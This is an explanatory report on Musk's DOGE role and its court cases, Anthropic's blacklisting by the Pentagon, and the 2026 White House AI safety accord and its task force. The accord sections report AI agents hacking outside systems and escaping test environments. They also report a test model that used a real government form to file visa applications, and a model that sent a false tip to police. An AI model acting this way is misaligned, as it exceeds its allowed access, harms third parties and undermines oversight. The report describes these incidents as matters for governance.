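In March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang, in Maryland, found that Musk had probably violated the Constitution by helping to close USAID, because he exercised the authority of an officer of the United States without being appointed as the Constitution requires. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later. It thought it likely that Musk had acted as an adviser and that officials with the authority to make the decisions had approved them. In May another federal judge, Tanya Chutkan, let a group of states go ahead with a similar claim. None of these rulings removed Musk from his post.

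Courts also split over DOGE's access to government data. On June 6, 2025, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit over the records continued. Three days later, Judge Denise Cote in New York ruled against DOGE in a case over the records of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. She wrote that DOGE staff were especially unlikely to have needed administrator access to any OPM system, as quoted in Privacy Daily's *District Judge Rules DOGE Lacks Need for Access to OPM Data* (2025).

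Cote gave her final ruling on October 20, 2026. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) summarises it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group involved in the case. She found that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act, one on disclosing personal records and one on keeping them secure. SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) reported that OPM had given 20 people administrator-level rights without the required privacy training. The government said the access was for modernising its technology, but Cote found nothing in the evidence to support this.

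Bates was less critical of DOGE. In his March 2026 opinion, he rejected the unions' claim that the DOGE Service had exceeded its legal powers, because they had not identified a specific, mandatory law that it broke. He left open whether the health and labor departments had violated the Privacy Act, because the two sides still disagreed about the facts.

DOGE used its access within days, but a final ruling on OPM took 21 months, and by then Musk had been out of government for well over a year. Cote has yet to decide on a remedy, and the plaintiffs still want DOGE's staff to delete any copies they kept, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The courts did little to restrain DOGE while Musk was running it, though the precedent they set may restrain similar teams in the future.

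### What Musk's companies gained and lost

Warren's office counted at least $2.37 billion in potential liability that Musk's companies faced from federal agencies before Trump took office. By June 2025 some of those cases had ended, and in more than 40 other matters regulators had taken no public action for months. The Space Force had awarded SpaceX launch contracts worth up to $5.9 billion. The Federal Aviation Administration had begun leasing equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The State Department appeared to back away from a $400 million purchase of armoured Teslas after a public outcry.

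The list is partisan, and Warren's office concedes that not everything on it was illegal. SpaceX was already the leading launch company, so it would have won some of this business under any president. In the same round of launch contracts, the Space Force gave nearly as much to a rival, United Launch Alliance.

The advocacy group Democracy Defenders Fund estimates in *Trump Administration Has Benefited Elon Musk's Businesses Across 25 Federal Agencies* (2026) that Musk's companies won $6.3 billion in federal contracts while he was at DOGE and at least $10 billion in the 17 months after he left. Noah describes this as a 2,200 percent return on Musk's political spending, which is roughly the $16.3 billion total divided by the $735 million or so he spent on the 2024 and 2026 elections. That percentage is a poor measure of profit because SpaceX has to build and launch things to earn the money.

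The details of particular decisions are better evidence of favour. Two of the largest awards, worth $4.2 billion and $2.3 billion, were for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. The Pentagon used an accelerated process and tailored the requirements so closely to SpaceX that some competitors decided not to bid. The Securities and Exchange Commission first sought $150 million from Musk over his purchase of Twitter, then settled for $1.5 million. The judge who approved the settlement wondered in writing whether the agency would treat anyone else so leniently. The Justice Department tried to block a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights group, accused xAI of breaking clean air rules at its data centres.

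The administration's policies hurt Tesla. Congress and Trump ended the tax credits for electric cars, changes to emissions rules did further damage, and tariffs raised the company's costs. Musk could not protect even his best-known business from policies that Trump cared about.

Federal sales of Grok are small by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and that summer it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same ceiling. In September xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each, when OpenAI and Anthropic were charging a dollar. The price was clearly meant to get officials used to the product. The Pentagon has since built Grok into some defence systems, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *Trump and Musk* (2026). Both agreements are weak evidence of a personal favour, because Musk had already quarrelled with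 Trump and his competitors got much the same terms.

### The break of June 2025

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, after a farewell in the Oval Office. He had already criticized Trump's main tax and spending bill, saying it would increase the deficit and undermine DOGE's work, according to International Business Times UK's *DOGE 'Still Exists' — and So Does Your Data*. Trump then dropped his nominee to run NASA, Jared Isaacman, a billionaire who had flown to space with SpaceX and was close to Musk.

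The quarrel became public on June 5. Trump suggested that the easiest way to save money was to end Musk's subsidies and contracts. Musk called for Trump's impeachment and said SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Tesla lost about $152 billion in market value in a day (*What did Musk get from Trump?*, thatnoisytrump.com, 2026).

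Neither man carried out his threat, and Musk withdrew his within hours. Trump could frighten Musk's shareholders very quickly, but he had no replacement for SpaceX's rockets. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts to see which ones it could cancel, and that officials had concluded most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA.

Musk had less success in politics. Congress passed the bill and Trump signed it on July 4. Musk announced a new political party the next day and later dropped the idea.

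### The end of DOGE and Musk's return

Several of DOGE's leaders left around the same time as Musk, including his longtime aide Steve Davis, who had run its daily operations. In November 2025 OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that DOGE "doesn't exist" as a centralised organisation. Two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that it was still active. The temporary organisation expired on schedule on July 4, 2026, but Trump's order set no end date for the wider DOGE Service or the teams in the agencies.

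Meanwhile Musk was repairing his relationship with Trump. Vice President JD Vance and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked privately on the reconciliation, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's longer report, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. In the spring of 2026, Musk was one of only two business executives Trump took to China on Air Force One. In September he sat at the head table at a White House dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping.

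Musk also resumed spending on elections. Democracy Defenders Fund puts his support for Republicans in the 2026 election cycle at more than $445 million, well above what he spent in 2024. He and Trump both had good reasons to make peace. Trump's party faced difficult midterm elections, and Musk's companies needed contracts and permits.

On September 29, 2026, Musk sat beside Trump at a White House lunch for technology executives and afterwards joined him in front of reporters, as a photograph with *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) shows. He and other executives signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that day. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists Isaacman, whom Trump had renominated the previous November, as a guest and the head of NASA. The day after the lunch, Defense Secretary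 Pete Hegseth said Musk would co-lead a three-person panel advising the Pentagon on future wars.

### How much of Musk's power was borrowed

Musk's authority over agencies, at least, came largely from Trump, and he lost it when Trump withdrew it. He held no Senate-confirmed office, and the White House itself said he had no power to make decisions. At a single meeting in early March 2025, after cabinet members had complained, Trump told them that they, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss.

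But Trump did not take the job away in a quarrel. Counting from the inauguration, Musk's 130-day limit ran out on May 30, the day of his farewell, and the public break came six days later. He might have found a way to stay if Trump had badly wanted him to, so the deadline doesn't prove that the two were still on good terms. Still, an ordinary employment rule that neither man had designed limited how long the arrangement could last in its original form.

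A second interpretation is that much of what Musk gained outlasted the quarrel, but the evidence differs considerably between data, staff and contracts.

Most of the DOGE data access that investigators have been able to check has ended. OPM told Cote's court that only five DOGE staff still worked at the agency and that none could see the records, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. The Social Security Administration says all its DOGE staff have left, though the plaintiffs in that case dispute this. Ending access does not delete any copies already made.

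In July 2026, nearly two dozen people who had come in through DOGE were still in government. Gavin Kliger had become chief data officer at the Pentagon, and Jeremy Lewin, who oversaw much of the dismantling of USAID, was running the State Department's foreign assistance. All of them hold political appointments, according to The Jackpot's *All Remaining DOGE Staff Are in Political Positions*, although some lawmakers had feared that such people had "burrowed in" by moving to permanent civil service jobs. Trump can therefore dismiss them at any time, and most will probably leave when he does. Musk had recruited them, but Trump kept them on even while the two men were quarrelling.

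The government's dependence on SpaceX, which predated DOGE, was the most durable part of Musk's power. NASA and the Pentagon already relied on his rockets when Trump took office, so the threat to cancel the contracts came to nothing. The new awards have deepened that reliance. Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator, said in October 2026 that the government was "putting too many eggs in one company's basket" in space. Members of both parties have also called for an investigation into Musk's role in a recent slowdown of the Starlink connections that Ukraine's army uses.

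Grok does not give Musk the same leverage over the government, because several other companies sell comparable or better models. But SpaceX, which launches the Pentagon's satellites, now owns Musk's AI company, xAI. A future president who tried to punish xAI would therefore be in a dispute with SpaceX too.

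## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was one of four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025. By the following February, the Pentagon was trying to force it out of military work because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for two purposes. Musk and Altman had both sought Trump's favour, but Amodei turned down the administration's terms. The dispute shows how much pressure an American government can put on an AI executive who refuses.

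### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, national security agencies had their own version of the model, Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

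Anthropic never allowed the Pentagon to use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets with no human involved. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) He supported partly autonomous weapons and thought full autonomy might one day be vital for defence, but said current AI was not reliable enough for it. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

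Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance was more a matter of principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

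The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about uses of AI that are legal, or that government lawyers might consider legal, but that Anthropic wanted to rule out. The Pentagon was not asking Anthropic to help it break the law.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

From December 2025, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes the tone as consistently respectful. But the disagreement was reaching the press, and in January Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies.

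On February 24 he met Hegseth. Anthropic's head of policy attended, and the government has not disputed her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

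Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the government had never applied the supply chain label to an American company. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this included Amazon, which sells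 cloud computing to the Pentagon and runs Anthropic's largest data centre.

Agencies uninvolved in the argument about weapons complied quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury had removed the company's models by the end of the following week.

The formal decision was narrower than Hegseth's post. A letter Anthropic received on March 4 excluded it from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat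 to national security.

Even so, the threat alone did some damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company had kept its federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her March 26 order, which had suspended most of the measures after four weeks.

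### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The first, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic's San Francisco suit challenged his use of this law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority to hear challenges.

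| Measure against Anthropic | Date in 2026 | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using its products | February 27 | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with it | February 27 | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2010 law | March 3 | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | March 3 | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

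In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, in which he complained that the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He finished it three days after Hegseth announced the decision. The law requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures first, and Lin found no sign that it had.

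She also examined Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued instead that the real risk was a "poisoned" future version. They also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

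The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

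On September 25 the same three-judge panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

The two courts disagreed about retaliation even though they were judging the same events, so the differences between the two laws do not explain the disagreement. The courts differed in how far they trusted the government's account of its own motives when it cited national security.

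The Washington ruling could affect many other companies. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority read the 2018 law. The law covers people who "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce" unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this wording referred to hostile actors. The majority held that "manipulate" can simply mean to operate or control something skilfully, so a supplier's motives do not matter.

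Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deliberate and deceptive subversion. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and the Pentagon had worked under them for two years. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could have grounds to blacklist a company for negotiating limits on its product.

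### Who should decide what AI is safe for

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin fairly described the government's position that the Pentagon, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. The best argument for this is accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, which writes the laws on war and surveillance, but they did not elect Amodei. If the law lets the government buy too much information about its citizens, Congress can change it. A supplier that adds its own rules is making national policy without any authority from voters.

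There is also a practical argument that commanders need to know a tool will work when they use it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

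The practical argument is weaker than it seems, at least for models already in service, because Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Worrying about future models is more reasonable, because a developer can train a model to refuse requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the military uses it. If those tests can't find hidden behaviour, the Pentagon has the same problem with every other supplier, including any that accepts all its terms.

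Anthropic's case begins with a seller's ordinary freedom to turn down business. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but he claimed to know how Claude fails. An engineer can likewise warn that a bridge cannot carry tanks without claiming authority over the army. This defence works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Amodei's objection would remain even if Claude worked perfectly.

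Amodei objected to surveillance on political grounds, and his January essay warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on for the judgement that trained troops show every day. In both uses he refused, AI would replace people whose cooperation a government has always needed. A clause allowing any lawful use gives no more protection than the law does, and in classified work the administration's own lawyers may be the only people who interpret it.

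The government's right to make military decisions and Anthropic's right to refuse a sale are compatible. The Pentagon could have decided that it needed a supplier without such limits, ended the contract and accepted Amodei's offer of an orderly handover. Lin said repeatedly that the Pentagon was free to do so. The serious conflict began when Hegseth also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

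### How easily the Pentagon could replace Claude

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the break with Anthropic. Amodei responded with an angry memo to his staff, which soon leaked. He called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and accused them of lying about it. On March 5 he apologised for the memo's tone, but noted that even OpenAI had since described the announcement of its deal as confusing.

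The main difference seems to have been that Anthropic wanted its contract to ban two uses, while OpenAI would rely on a safety layer. This layer would presumably be a set of technical checks around the model, which might block some requests without giving OpenAI a contractual right to forbid a lawful use. Lin's ruling does not reproduce OpenAI's contract, and a competitor's memo is a poor guide to its terms. But Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract, so any company that signed afterwards would have faced the clause Anthropic had rejected.

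According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries and retired senior military officers also filed in support of Anthropic.

The Pentagon found a company that would sign within a few hours, but removing Claude took much longer. Almost a month after Trump's order, the military was still using it, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that the military relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in the war with Iran, and credits the model with enabling more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours. Anthropic did not use this dependence as leverage. Amodei promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with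 support from the company's engineers, for as long as a transition required and the government permitted.

The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which the company announced in April and offered to selected organisations for defending their software against hackers. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Lin cites news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

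Anthropic's position was therefore stronger than Hegseth suggested when he mentioned his many other suppliers. It was still weaker than that of SpaceX, because the administration had found most of SpaceX's contracts too important to cancel. A government can replace a language model within months if several companies offer something similar. A company with a clearly better model is harder to replace, but only until its competitors catch up.

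This also limits what one company's refusal can achieve. Amodei kept his own product out of two uses, at least on paper, but he could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's. Other executives saw the consequences of his refusal, which makes it harder to tell whether those who later accepted the Pentagon's terms did so willingly or out of fear.

### Amodei's dinner with Trump

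The Pentagon did not soften its position after Lin's ruling. In early September, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, as the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported. Meanwhile, Trump spent weeks dismissing Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down.

On Sunday, September 27, two days after the Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit, Trump had a private dinner with Amodei. It was their first one-on-one meeting, according to the Washington Post report quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026). *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described the invitation as a sign of thawing relations. Trump had not changed his mind about AI, however. Hours earlier, he had said he was for "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026, *Let’s go and let’s win*).

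Seven months before the dinner, Trump had written that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. The dinner suggests that he did not consider the break permanent, and Amodei signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety two days later. But a dinner is weak evidence of an alliance, and neither man is known to have given the other anything that would settle the dispute. Trump could order the Pentagon to withdraw its designation at any time, while Amodei would have to win in court or persuade the administration to drop it. Accepting the disputed clause might not be enough, because government lawyers told Lin they feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said.

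On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its lawsuit, arguing that the September ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

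Since 2018, the full D.C. Circuit has overturned rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, therefore expected it to take up Anthropic's case as well. As of November 20, when he wrote, the request for it to do so was still pending, and the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

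## The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, four days after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, Dario Amodei went to lunch at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it too. In the accord, the companies promise several kinds of checks on their most advanced models. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Stargate and DOGE each grew out of Trump's dealings with a few executives, but the accord covers six competing companies, which raises the question of whether a president can form an alliance with most of an industry at once.

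### The lunch and what led to it

Two weeks earlier, in mid-September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, paused a live interview at a summit run by the technology podcast *All-In* to take a call from Trump. The audience cheered as Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", according to Basu (2026) in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*.

But the fears had some basis in recent events. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and Meta had disclosed that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports the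 poll and describes opposition to data centres across the country. The opposition was a problem for Republicans, who faced midterm elections on November 3.

After the private lunch, Trump took the executives out to the White House driveway and answered questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, joined them. Trump said the agreement was almost like a constitution and pulled Meta's Mark Zuckerberg forward to explain it.

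Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Sam Altman, who had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

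### Four layers of control

The accord consists of one page of text and a page of signatures, which Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The risks to watch for include hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. The company should also make sure its models do not break into computer systems themselves.
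2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers control the books, internal auditors test those controls, an outside accounting firm examines them, and a committee of directors oversees the process. But the law requires most of this and punishes companies and auditors who cheat. Accountants also have detailed standards for judging whether books are acceptable. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards for AI safety, which suggests that their outside auditors had no agreed test yet.

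The accord has no penalties or timetable and creates no new legal duties. Johnson called it a "statement of principles" and said the commitments were voluntary. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong.

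Trump is partly right about this incentive. A company gains when customers lose confidence in a competitor, so it has some reason to expose that competitor's failures. It also has a reason to keep quiet, because a scandal at one company can bring regulation for all of them. The accord is voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an independent audit and never held one would take a legal risk.

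The document also says that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", the Associated Press reported. The signatories committed to the four layers whether or not that happens.

### How Sacks, Amodei and outside critics read it

David Sacks, a technology investor and a host of *All-In*, was Trump's AI czar during the first year of the administration and still advises him. In a post on X, he credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for making AI safe. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says Sacks treated the accord as mission accomplished. Amodei called the accord only "a start". He told reporters that AI carried very real risks and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

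Sacks can cite the accord's voluntary commitments when someone proposes a law, and Amodei can cite its sentence about codifying them. The accord's vagueness probably made it easier for six companies with different views on regulation to sign.

Outside experts also disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, given the recent hacking incidents, and expected such incidents to have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that he thinks pushes developers into unsafe decisions.

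The companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. In July 2023, for example, seven AI companies gave Joe Biden voluntary commitments that included outside testing of their models. Such measures did not prevent the incidents of 2026, which is a good reason to doubt that a new promise of the same kind will do much.

The fourth layer could still make a difference. On the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More internal monitoring helps little if managers ignore the results. A committee of independent directors who receive the warnings directly could overrule those managers, if the directors are willing to slow down a product.

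### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump told reporters after the lunch that he might appoint about ten people to watch over the arrangement. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

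The Force had no budget and no authority from Congress when Trump announced it, but its leaders have considerable powers in their own offices. Ferguson can investigate companies and take them to court. He had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their testing environments. He was present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord.

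The Force's first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and used that. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that officials processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself informed the government.

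The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders warned that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". No law required disclosure to the Force, so the warning depended on what its members could do to a company by other means.

The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is designing a system through which companies will warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

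Michael is an awkward choice for Anthropic, which would now have to tell him promptly about its worst mistakes. He wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, a decision the department was still defending in court. Companies without a dispute with the Pentagon have less to fear from the same reporting system.

The task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Sacks co-chairs Trump's science council, and Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen are members. If the council writes the report, Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, could help decide how dangerous the government considers his own products, an arrangement that can lead to capture.

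On October 16, the government's standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies also ask developers to share near-misses, preserve evidence and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

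Hoefer points out that regulators, prosecutors and people suing a company can use its candid reports too. A record of what engineers knew and when helps prevent the next accident, but it may also prove negligence. Reporting can be slow. In another Anthropic incident, one of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

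In mid-November the Force reportedly advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog. The post gives the date of the meeting both as a Thursday and as November 14, which was a Saturday, so its details may be unreliable. If the main point is right, the Force replaced a threat with an exchange in which the government would learn early what the most advanced models do when they escape control, and companies would get regulatory protection they could not buy.

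A more lasting exchange may follow. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, a private body that writes rules and fines its members under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body for AI could give the accord the enforcement it lacks, but it could also let the largest developers write rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

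### Donations and a possible public stake

People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the largest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million that year, according to federal election records cited by The Straits Times. This was much less than Musk's spending, but a very large sum for two people to give in support of a president who cannot run again.

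Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was another major backer. The super PAC opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, especially by individual states, and supports candidates in both parties. Sacks has endorsed a separate midterm campaign, with more than $100 million to spend, meant to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favour tougher rules.

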